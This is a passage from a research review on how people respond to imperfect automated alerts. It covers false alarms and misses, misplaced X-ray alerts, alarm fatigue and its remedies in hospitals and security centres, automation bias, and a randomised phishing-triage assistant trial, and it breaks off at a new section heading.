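Fear of missing something may also explain an asymmetry between the effects of false alarms and misses. If so, either type of error could easily weaken people's reliance on the aid when it gives no alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, take this idea from Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* and examine it with 72 students. The students saw a blurry image for one second, along with an aid's verdict, and decided whether the image contained the digit 3. They gained 10 points for a correct decision, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 2 for taking a second look. The researchers described the task to some students as cancer screening and to others as sorting two types of tissue.

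When the aid was prone to false alarms, students often rechecked both alerts and silences in the cancer version, but they rechecked much less in the tissue version. When the aid's alerts and silences were both right 80% of the time, students rechecked silences more often than alerts, which is consistent with a fear of missing something. The evidence that false alarms in particular weaken reliance is less convincing, because the interaction between the type of aid and the type of verdict was not statistically significant.

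Participants in an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010), also in Schuler's review, may have treated false alarms and misses much alike, reacting to the proportional increase in errors. Their compliance without checking fell by about 25% when the share of alerts that were real fell from 90% to 70%. Their reliance on the tool's silence fell by as much when the share of silences that were right fell from 98% to 93%. In percentage points, they were four times as sensitive to errors in silence, which makes reliance look fragile. But the proportional increases in errors were similar, as the share of wrong alerts tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of wrong silences rose by a factor of 3.5, from 2% to 7%.

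Users sometimes perform better when an alert misses fewer threats, even if it gives more false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to do a tracking task while watching a cockpit display for aircraft on a collision course. The basic on-off alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in another. Pilots complied less with the alert in the second case, but their accuracy and tracking were both better.

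In this case, the extra false alarms only slightly lowered the share of alerts that were real, from 78% to 72%, while the share of silences that were correct rose from 71% to 82%. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, only 56% of alerts from the false-alarm-prone system were real, so the two results are compatible. However, the pilots' alerts were compared across two separate experiments, which is less reliable than a comparison within one.

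Tests of driving warnings gave a less favourable result for false alarms. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed licensed drivers dashcam clips with warning beeps. When the beeps missed 20% of hazards but never sounded falsely, drivers responded sooner, by about 400 milliseconds with the earliest beeps. In a later experiment, the beeps also sounded when there was no hazard, and they no longer helped, even when 80% of them were right. However, every clip in the earlier experiment contained a hazard, while only half did in the later one. Drivers in the later experiment also located hazards with 93% accuracy, which left little room for the beeps to help.

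Schuler's meta-analysis covers a wider range of tasks, combining 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once and had an imperfect aid for one of them. For every 10-point rise in the share of alerts that were real, the share of alerts people followed without checking rose by about 7 points. For every 10-point rise in the share of silences that were right, the share of silences people relied on without checking rose by about 9 points. The difference between these two increases was not statistically significant.

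People checked more often as the aid became less accurate. They checked alerts more often than they blindly followed them when fewer than about 70% of alerts were real, and checked silences more often than they blindly relied on them when fewer than about 60% of silences were right. These thresholds are rough because only three studies measured how often people checked alerts, and only two measured how often they checked silences. The meta-analysis also can't show whether false alarms reduce reliance, because Schuler compared responses to silence only with the accuracy of silence.

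The evidence that false alarms reduce or delay compliance is therefore strong, but the evidence that they also reduce reliance on the tool's silence is mixed. When threats are rare, false alarms usually far outnumber misses, so they would influence users' behaviour far more overall even if one false alarm had no more effect than one miss.

On a phone, a screening tool's misses may hardly affect how much users rely on it. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial, so the students learned about each miss they had failed to catch. A phone user who ignores a scam the tool missed, or loses money without connecting the loss to the absence of a warning, gets no such feedback and has no reason to start checking for scams themselves.

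### Alerts in the wrong place

An alert can also draw attention to the wrong part of a case. If an explosives detector marks a harmless object in a bag that contains a knife, the alert is a false alarm for explosives, but the bag does contain a threat. The officer may inspect the marked object, see that it is harmless and clear the bag.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional screeners at an international airport. They analysed the results of 99, after excluding those with unusually low detection rates or incomplete sessions. Each screener judged 534 realistic X-ray images, with up to 15 seconds for each. Of these images, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife.

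A simulated explosives detector put a red frame around suspicious areas. It flagged 48 of the 64 bombs, a hit rate of 75%, and raised 32 wrong alerts, a false alarm rate of 7%. The researchers varied only where the wrong alerts appeared:

| Group | Wrong alerts on harmless bags | Wrong alerts on bags with a gun elsewhere | Wrong alerts on bags with a knife elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
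| Misplaced alerts only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Mixed | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Both groups with misplaced alerts missed more knives than the group with false alarms only, by about 8 percentage points. Guns are easier to recognise, and only the mixed group detected significantly fewer of them. All three groups found 90% to 93% of the bombs, including most of those the detector missed. Response times did not differ significantly, so screeners in the groups that missed more knives weren't simply rushing.

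The hit rate covers all 32 knives, although at most half of them came with a misplaced alert. If the alerts lowered detection only on those images, the hit rate there would have fallen by about 16 points in the misplaced-only group and 32 points in the mixed group. But seeing misplaced alerts may also have made screeners worse on other images. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a misplaced alert leads people to stop searching too early, but they didn't track eye movements, which could have tested this.

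Screeners complied with correct alerts much more than with wrong ones, so they weren't following the detector blindly. They complied least with wrong alerts in the misplaced-only group. Huegli and colleagues think this group learned to treat a wrong alert as a sign of a threat elsewhere in the bag. The mixed group couldn't learn such a simple rule, and its situation is closer to a real checkpoint.

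The experiment took place at one airport, and 24% of the images contained a threat. At real checkpoints the figure is about 2% to 4%, including the artificial threats that airports insert to test their staff. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced alerts to do more harm when threats are this rare. They recommend sending every bag with an explosives alert to a second search, while screeners continue to examine the X-ray image for other threats.

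A phishing tool could cause a similar problem by highlighting a harmless link in an email whose real danger is a fake invoice. The recipient might check the link and then trust the rest of the email. A test that measures only whether the tool flagged the email would count this email as a hit. This is only an analogy, but it gives developers a reason to test whether people notice threats outside the highlighted area.

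### Why rated trust and behaviour can diverge

The screeners also rated their trust in the detector on a seven-point scale. The averages were 2.86 with false alarms only, 3.02 with misplaced alerts only and 3.04 with both, and the differences were not statistically significant. A manager could not have told from these ratings that misplaced alerts were causing screeners to miss knives.

Jackson and colleagues similarly found that two aids lost about the same amount of trust, but people complied more with one aid's alerts and relied more on the other's silence. Two tools can get the same rating even though people use them differently, because people usually rate the tool as a whole on a questionnaire, with statements such as "The system is reliable", but respond to a particular alert or silence when they use it.

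People can also respond only to errors they know about. Huegli and colleagues' screeners received no feedback during the main test, so a screener who missed a knife after a misplaced alert would not have known. The researchers suggest that screeners based their trust on how well the detector found explosives, which was the same in every group.

Users' behaviour depends on more than trust. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists the tool's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and earlier experience with the tool as other influences. An analyst with a long queue may follow a tool they distrust because they have no time to check it, and a cautious analyst may check a tool they trust. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026), who studied 17 military aviators in a flight simulation, say it is still unclear how closely stated trust matches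 actual use.

Surveys can show that users dislike a tool or plan to turn it off. To find out whether users comply with its alerts and rely on it when it gives none, operators need to record what users do in both cases.

### Users of scam and phishing warnings

Much less is known about how ordinary users respond to errors in scam and phishing warnings. The July 2026 paper *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* reports two user studies. In one, 100 people judged 12 conversations without a tool. They identified 73.5% of the scams but recognised only 49.5% of the harmless conversations as safe, with "not sure" counted as wrong.

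People who are already this suspicious may not recognise a false alarm, which could slow the cry-wolf effect. A false alarm may also confirm their mistaken suspicion. The conversations that divided participants most were often harmless, and the detector has trouble with similar cases. It raised false alarms on 5 of 76 harmless conversations (6.6%) that the researchers had written to resemble scams, including one in which a relative asked for help with money. This is more than twice its false-alarm rate on ordinary chats.

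In the other study, 45 people used the detector and gave their opinion of its verdicts. They fully agreed with 66% of its 270 scam warnings, partly agreed with 21% and disagreed with 12%. They chose a safe action after 87% of the warnings. Even when they disagreed, they chose a safe action two thirds of the time, so their behaviour again differed from their stated opinion. They continued the conversation after 21% of the warnings they disagreed with, until the warnings became more obvious.

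These figures combine responses to correct and incorrect warnings, so they can't show how people respond to a false alarm, although one of the study's aims was to examine reactions to the detector's mistakes. The distinction matters because a safe action that prevents a loss after a correct warning may cut off a genuine contact after a false alarm. The study was also exploratory and had no control group. Each person took part in only one session, so it can't show whether responses decline over months of use.

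Its trust ratings are even less informative. Average trust in AI safety advice rose from 3.89 to 4.60 out of 5 after people used the detector, and no participant's rating fell on any of the four measures. The researchers find this uniformity suspicious and think it reflects a wish to please, a habit of agreeing or ratings near the top of the scale more than a real effect of the detector.

In 69% of the 116 cases where participants correctly identified a scam, they did so later in the conversation than the detector. The detector typically raised its warning around the fifth message, before many users had seen enough to be convinced. A correct warning that early can look like a false alarm, so it could contribute to the cry-wolf effect.

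## How alarm fatigue arises and how to reduce it

Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alerts after a person has seen many of them. One cause is the cry-wolf effect, in which users learn that most alerts are false. Another is habituation, in which users stop noticing a warning that always looks the same, even if it is always right. A third is overload, when alerts arrive faster than anyone can check them.

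The causes need different remedies. Redesigning a warning might help a phone user who taps through it without reading it, but an analyst who has 500 alerts and time for 50 needs a different remedy, such as more analysts to share the work.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Remedies that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Cry-wolf effect | Responses improve when more of the alerts are real, even if there are just as many | Remove alerts that are usually false |
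| Habituation | Responses to accurate warnings decline with repetition, then recover after a break or a change in appearance | Show the warning less often or vary how it looks |
| Overload | Nobody opens some alerts, and responses improve when there are fewer | Remove, merge or rank alerts, or send them to fewer people |

### Telling the causes apart

Brain imaging gives the most direct evidence of habituation. Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015) quotes an early study in which activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Each person saw 40 security warnings four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed,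 for example by gaining a red background or an animation. Attention declined more slowly for the changing warnings. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline over the week.

Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment to test whether people obey warnings, which a scan can't show. For three weeks, 102 students installed three apps a day from an Android app store that the researchers secretly controlled. The researchers told them to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. About half the students, chosen at random, saw permission warnings that always looked the same, and the rest saw warnings that kept changing in appearance. Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. By the end, students who saw the unchanging warnings rejected 55%, and those who saw the changing ones rejected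 76%.

Both groups saw the same mix of requests, so the 21-point gap is good evidence of habituation. The 11-point decline among students with changing warnings may instead have happened because they learned that the warnings rarely mattered. About 63% of all the warnings listed only safe permissions, and the risky apps never did any harm.

Besides reducing compliance, false alarms may make people worse at recognising attacks. In a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, which *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reviews, some participants trained on simulated security alarms of which 52% were real, and others on alarms of which 12% were real. All of them then judged alarms of which 32% were real. Those who had trained with more real attacks caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. Distrust alone would have made the other group report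 fewer threats, real or false, so they probably also did worse because they had seen few real attacks.

The best evidence on overload comes from medicine. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed 1.27 million reminders about things like overdue vaccines, along with 326,000 drug alerts. These went to 112 primary care clinicians in the New York area between 2010 and 2013. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder.

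When clinicians get more reminders, the share they accept may fall more because their time is limited than because they pay less attention. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.6 per visit. If the clinician gets four and accepts 14%, that is 0.56 per visit, which is almost the same number despite the much lower acceptance rate.

Habituation seems to depend on the alert. Ancker and colleagues found no sign of it with six newly introduced reminders, as acceptance did not decline over the following months. But they cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

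Clinicians who got more repeated reminders about the same patient also accepted fewer reminders. This is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems, because an ignored reminder will often appear again at the next visit, so low acceptance could cause the repeats.

### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

The override rate, or the share of alerts that users dismiss, is very high in hospitals. Ancker and colleagues cite older estimates of 49% to 96%, and the clinicians in their own study accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), override rates for medication alerts can still exceed 90%.

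People often treat such numbers as proof of alarm fatigue, but ignoring an alert can be sensible. Checking is worthwhile only if

share of alerts that are real × loss that a check prevents > cost of a check

In the example of 10,000 messages, 15.4% of alerts at the sensitive setting are real, so checking an alert is worthwhile only if ignoring a real scam would cost at least 6.5 times as much as the check. If an ignored scam costs the user $20 on average, the invented figure used earlier, checking an alert is worth about $3. That justifies a quick look at the sender's number, but not half an hour on hold with the bank.

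A successful phishing attack can cost an employer far more than six or seven five-minute checks, so security analysts should check nearly every alert if they have time. If they don't, they have to skip some, and a high override rate may then reflect short staffing more than inattention.

The user may also have information that the tool lacks. Drug allergy alerts, for example, often go off for patients who have already taken the drug safely. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert that prompted doctors to treat high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (about 60%). In 650 of those cases, the reason they gave was that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are mostly good reasons, but a doctor in a hurry can pick one from a menu without intending to follow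 through.

Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, can be useless even when they are correct. In *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* (2026), at most 21% of a model's alerts were correct. That many false alarms could be acceptable, because each hour of delay in treatment raises the risk of death by about 8%, according to a figure cited in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026). But clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) said that sepsis alerts were rarely accurate and rarely told them anything new. A doctor who is already treating a patient for sepsis gains nothing from a correct alert and can dismiss it without harm.

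Asking users whether they feel fatigued can mislead, because people who have given up on the tool may report little fatigue. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some staff reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they no longer relied on them.

Reviewing a sample of the alerts that users dismissed is more informative than the override rate. If users are choosing well, a much smaller share of dismissed alerts than of accepted ones will be real. If they are dismissing alerts without looking, the two shares will be similar. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody made a decision, to detect overload. An override rate can't separate these alerts from ones that someone considered and rejected.

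Ignoring some alarms is dangerous, though. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and sometimes turned them off.

### Browser warnings and security centres

Browser warnings are probably the closest well-studied equivalent of a scam warning on a phone. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings shown during normal browsing. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify that a connection is secure. For Chrome, they continued past 70.2% of SSL warnings, according to WeLiveSecurity's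 *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013).

These figures are old, and browsers have since changed, but they show that ordinary users don't ignore every warning. The researchers gave two possible explanations for the 70.2%: users were ignoring valid warnings, or Chrome was showing too many invalid ones. The click-through rate doesn't show which is right. The rate also depends on how often the browser repeats the warning for a site the user has already accepted, since each repeat adds another click.

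Overload is easiest to see in a security operations centre, where analysts monitor an organisation's computers for attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), studied four years of network alerts at an American supercomputing centre. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% were connected with a successful attack. If all nine members of its security team had spent eight hours a day only on alerts, they would have had 2 to 11 seconds for each one. In practice, software handled some alerts automatically.

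Of the alerts, 49% were what security analysts call benign triggers, meaning that the rule correctly detected something that had a legitimate explanation, such as outdated software that the organisation had decided to keep. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 security practitioners and found that benign triggers account for most of what practitioners call false positives. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove these alerts, because the detections are already correct. The detector would need information about what the organisation considers acceptable.

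Even with so many alerts, network alerts could not detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. Lowering the threshold further wouldn't detect an attack that leaves no trace in the data the tool monitors.

### Removing low-value alerts

The most direct remedy is to stop showing alerts that rarely matter. A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units limited drug interaction warnings to combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports that the number of high-risk combinations given to patients, relative to the number of drugs administered, fell by 12%. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU*, monitoring also improved when doctors couldn't avoid such a combination, and patients had shorter stays.

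This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because the trial measured what patients received and not just how many alerts doctors accepted. But only five of the nine units had interaction alerts beforehand, so the 12% combines the benefit of reducing alerts in those units with the benefit of introducing them in the other four. The 12% also leaves out lower-risk combinations, which may have become more common after their alerts were removed.

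Software can also remove alerts one at a time. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at the security company Sophos that learns from how analysts handled similar alerts. If it predicts that they would almost certainly not investigate a new alert, it closes the alert before they see it. Over six months and about 3.1 million alerts, it cut the number that analysts saw by 61%.

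The system had a false negative rate of 1.36%, which amounts to less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, the same security event also produced another alert that the system handled correctly. Sophos measures this by still sending analysts a sample, drawn from every category, of the alerts that the system would have closed. Any tool that hides alerts needs a check like this, since users can't report mistakes in alerts they never see. Because the check treats the analysts' judgement as correct, it doesn't catch threats that both the system and the analysts would dismiss.

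A cruder method is to add an exclusion, which makes a rule ignore a harmless program that keeps triggering it. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added. They lasted about as long even when the rule was the only one in the collection for detecting a particular attack technique.

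Each exclusion prevents false alarms, but some also create an opening for attackers. An attacker with no special access to the computer could exploit 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location by giving a program a matching file name. Dhananjeyan and U didn't measure how many attacks got through this way. A scam detector that ignored every message containing a certain delivery company's name would have the same weakness. Putting an expiry date on each exclusion would at least force someone to reconsider it.

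### Merging and muting repeats

In Ancker and colleagues' data, about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts repeated one that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Merging or muting these repeats looks like an easy improvement. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) found that clinicians were more likely to override an alert as the number of alerts grew. It suggests letting them snooze an alert for a year if the patient already tolerates the drug.

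Many hospitals let staff mute sepsis alerts for a period. This can also hide a later, correct alert, because patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early on. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) modelled this muting and found that the tool's AUC fell to 0.53. The AUC measures how well scores separate patients with and without sepsis, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

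A tool can safely suppress a repeated warning only if nothing relevant has changed. Ten copies of the same scam text need only one warning. But if a user dismisses a warning about a friendly stranger, and the stranger asks for money a week later, the tool should warn again.

Browser designers face a similar choice about when to repeat a site warning that a user has dismissed. Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember* (2016), argue that if the user thinks the warning is a false alarm, repeating it undermines trust in the browser without making anyone safer. But some users change their minds, so never asking again has a drawback too. They compared six rules for how long a browser should remember the user's decision in a field experiment lasting several months. They report substantial differences between the rules, so this setting is worth testing before release.

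### Ranking alerts by urgency

When staff have too many alerts to check, they can start with the most urgent. Many security tools label alerts by severity, but these labels can be poor guides. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) compares these labels with a risk score that also uses the surrounding alerts. The score rises when one computer triggers many alerts within a minute or several different kinds within an hour. Rare alerts and those that don't recur at regular intervals also score higher.

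They then calculated how many real alerts analysts would find with time to check only the top 10%. The table shows the two datasets, out of eight, in which real alerts were rarest.

| Dataset | Real alerts | False alerts | Real alerts in the top 10%, by severity | Real alerts in the top 10%, by risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS Suricata | 44 | 9,142 | 28.6 on average | 43 |
| DEDALE Sigma | 51 | 1,768 | 7.7 on average | 50 |

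In the second dataset, picking alerts at random would have found about 5 of the 51 real ones, so the severity labels were barely better than chance. The risk score missed only one real alert in each dataset while cutting the work by 90%.

Ranking reduces overload much more than it reduces the cry-wolf effect. In the first dataset, the top 10% of alerts is about 919, so even with the better ranking, only about 5% of the alerts analysts opened would be real.

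No analysts took part, and seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users, though the score also worked well on the eighth, which came from a real company. The best version has to wait about half an hour for other alerts to arrive. That delay may be acceptable in a queue of security alerts, but a scam warning has to appear before the user replies. A version that uses only earlier alerts can rank new ones immediately, but its average AUC was 17% lower.

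Evidence from hospitals is more limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) notes that single-site studies have shown that grading alerts by urgency is feasible, which is much easier than showing that it prevents harm.

### Sending alerts to fewer people

Some alerts are correct but reach someone who can't act on them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert meant for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when outpatient clinicians opened a patient's record. Sending it only to the admitting staff would reduce interruptions without making detection worse.

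The evidence that routing alerts improves responses is mostly indirect. In Ancker and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, so responses may depend on who receives the alert, although both rates are very low. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) recommends both routing by role and removing low-value messages, so it is hard to tell how much routing contributes. Sending alerts to fewer people also leaves fewer who might notice a real threat. An alert sent to a single analyst should go to someone else if that analyst doesn't respond in time.

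### Varying a warning's appearance

Randomised evidence supports changing how warnings look, although this doesn't reduce the number of alerts. In Vance and colleagues' app store experiment, varying the warnings' appearance nearly halved the share of risky apps that students failed to reject by the end. The researchers rotated 16 designs, half of them animated, to keep the changes novel.

The experiment lasted only three weeks, so the benefit may fade as people get used to the changes. Varying the design could also help scammers imitate a phone's warnings, because users would no longer know what a genuine one looks like. Keeping one symbol fixed and changing the rest might reduce that risk.

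Making people notice every warning suits tools whose warnings are usually right. If 85% of a tool's warnings are false, this will mostly draw people's attention to false alarms, and they may learn to distrust the tool sooner.

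## How overreliance arises and how to limit it

Overreliance leads people to follow a tool when it is wrong, unlike alarm fatigue, which leads them to ignore correct advice. An analyst might quarantine a genuine invoice because the tool flagged it. They might also close a report of real phishing because the tool called the email harmless, and so miss a threat they might have caught alone. Romeo and Conti (2025) call these errors of commission and errors of omission, respectively, in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experiments. Automation bias is the usual name for the tendency behind both.

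Employers often keep a person in the process to catch the tool's mistakes. This works only if the person could catch those mistakes without the tool and still catches them after seeing its answer.

### Why people follow a wrong tool

Following advice takes less work than checking it. Romeo and Conti connect overreliance with the "cognitive miser" hypothesis that people avoid mental effort when they can. They summarise an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which found more overreliance when the tool's output was harder to check. An alert is usually easier to check than the absence of one, because it points to something. If there is no alert, checking means searching the whole email for anything the tool missed. Romeo and Conti's review also includes Matzen and colleagues (2024), who found that people had more trouble detecting an AI's misses than its false alarms.

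People may also search less for themselves once a tool has searched for them. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 10 breast screening readers in the UK's National Health Service. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 with it at least six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at fewer points per second on these images (0.44 instead of 0.47). This 6% drop seems too small to explain why they missed nearly half the cancers they had detected before, so they probably also judged what they saw differently.

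A tool that directs a user's attention can help when it is right. In another eye-tracking study, described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), radiologists with AI support spent more of their attention on suspicious areas and detected cancer more accurately.

Anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust too little, could explain why they judge the same evidence differently. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024), people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Wrong advice can also mislead people when it is attributed to a human expert. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which such advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about as much as wrong advice attributed to AI.

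The evidence is weakest for diffused responsibility, in which people are less careful because they think someone else is handling the problem. Some radiologists studied in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) fit this description. They assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and worried little about its misses. Thomas Dratsch, a radiologist who studies automation bias, has suggested that making users feel accountable can reduce it, according to RSNA. But Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found that stressing responsibility to people selecting job candidates with an AI dashboard had no significant effect on how carefully they checked the AI's recommendations.

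Accountability can even increase overreliance on alerts. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI alert they doubted, because ignoring it could have legal consequences.

### Measuring overreliance

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people agree with the tool, but agreement is high whenever both are usually right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers therefore need to know the correct answer for each case to measure either one.

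Even agreement with a wrong answer doesn't prove overreliance, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. The person's unaided judgement matters too:

| Person's own judgement | The tool is right | The tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreement reveals nothing about reliance | Switching to the tool's answer is overreliance |
| Wrong | Keeping their own answer is under-reliance | Both made the same mistake, perhaps independently |

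*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* shows how easily cases missed by both the AI and the user can be mistaken for evidence of overreliance. In this 2026 study, an AI read each mammogram first and a radiologist read it second. The radiologists missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. Most of the missed cancers were small or subtle, so the radiologists might have missed them even without relying on the AI's failure to flag them.

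Researchers can find out what people would have decided alone by recording their judgement before they see the advice. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this. But committing to an answer may itself make people less willing to switch, so the method can understate overreliance on a tool that shows its verdict immediately. Researchers can instead give the same cases to a control group with no tool. Overreliance is then the error rate among people who saw the wrong advice minus the error rate in the control group. This measures only the average effect and can't identify which individuals changed their minds.

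Researchers can also ask people why they switched. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents changed some ratings because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. Both kinds of change count as agreement with the AI, but only the first was based on new evidence in the image.

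### The phishing triage trial

The most relevant test for threat screening is a randomised trial of Microsoft's phishing triage assistant. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft and assigned them to three groups. The 52 controls judged emails in random order with no AI. Another 56 analysts saw the assistant's verdict on each email, could read a short explanation, and received the flagged emails before the others. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order but didn't know AI was involved.

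The emails came from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, of which 11 were malicious. The assistant had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors. He reversed its verdict on some emails and replaced the explanation with a plausible one from a similar email. Each analyst judged 25 emails:

- four malicious emails that the assistant had flagged
- one harmless email with a planted "malicious" verdict
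- 19 harmless emails that the assistant had cleared
- one malicious email with a planted "not malicious" verdict

Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless email, and were paid more if they were fast and accurate.

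| Assistant's verdict | Errors by analysts who saw it | Errors by controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 12% | 18% | −6 points, not significant |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% | +6 points, not significant |
| Not malicious, correct | 14% | 35% | −21 points |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% | +29 points |

Analysts who saw the assistant's verdicts missed 46% of the threats it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for the control group, who didn't see the verdicts. The analysts who saw the verdicts also mistook 54% of the wrongly flagged emails for threats, but the control group mistook 48% of the same emails. Without the control group, the assistant would have seemed to cause all of the mistakes on flagged emails.

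The measure of compliance and reliance that Wiczorek and colleagues proposed shows the same pattern. When calculated from the percentages in the table, it shows that an alert lowered the analysts' own threshold for calling an email malicious by about 0.2, while a clearance raised it by about 0.8. Among cleared emails, they could tell threats from harmless emails almost as well as controls could (*d′* of 1.2 compared with 1.3). They evidently still used their own judgment, but wanted much stronger evidence before they overruled a clearance.

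Some of that caution was reasonable. Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a threat and one for correctly identifying a harmless email, so the best policy was to call an email malicious if the probability that it was a threat exceeded 20%. An analyst who believed Bono's figures would start with a 5% probability for an email the tool had cleared, and would need fairly strong evidence to raise that above 20%. Even perfectly rational users will therefore accept some of an accurate tool's errors.

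The analysts also gained from the assistant's correct verdicts. Analysts who saw the verdicts and reviewed all 25 emails would catch about 4.1 of the five threats, the same as controls, but raise 3.2 false alarms instead of 7.1. In this mix of emails, overreliance cancelled out the improvement in threats caught but left a large reduction in false alarms.

The trial is too small to establish Bono's conclusion that analysts don't accept the assistant's alerts without checking them. Each analyst saw only one wrong alert, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the 6-point difference runs from −13 to +25 points. The increase in missed threats is more certain, with an interval of roughly 12 to 46 points.

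The order of the emails could explain part of that increase. Analysts who saw the verdicts always reached the wrongly cleared threat after the five flagged emails, among a long run of harmless ones, while controls could reach it at any point. Error rates from the group that got the same order without verdicts could separate the effect of order from that of advice, but Bono doesn't give them for the planted emails.

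Microsoft was also testing its own product on its own employees' emails. The table of times per email has inconsistent units. For analysts who saw the verdicts, it lists 2.8 seconds for malicious emails and 1.8 for harmless ones, but 50.5 seconds for the "full corpus". These numbers would make sense if the first two were minutes per email and the last was minutes for the whole queue, since five malicious and 20 harmless emails would then take 50 minutes.

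The result may not fully apply to phones, because the assistant gave an explicit "not malicious" verdict with reasons, which is probably more persuasive than the absence of a scam warning.

### When experience protects people

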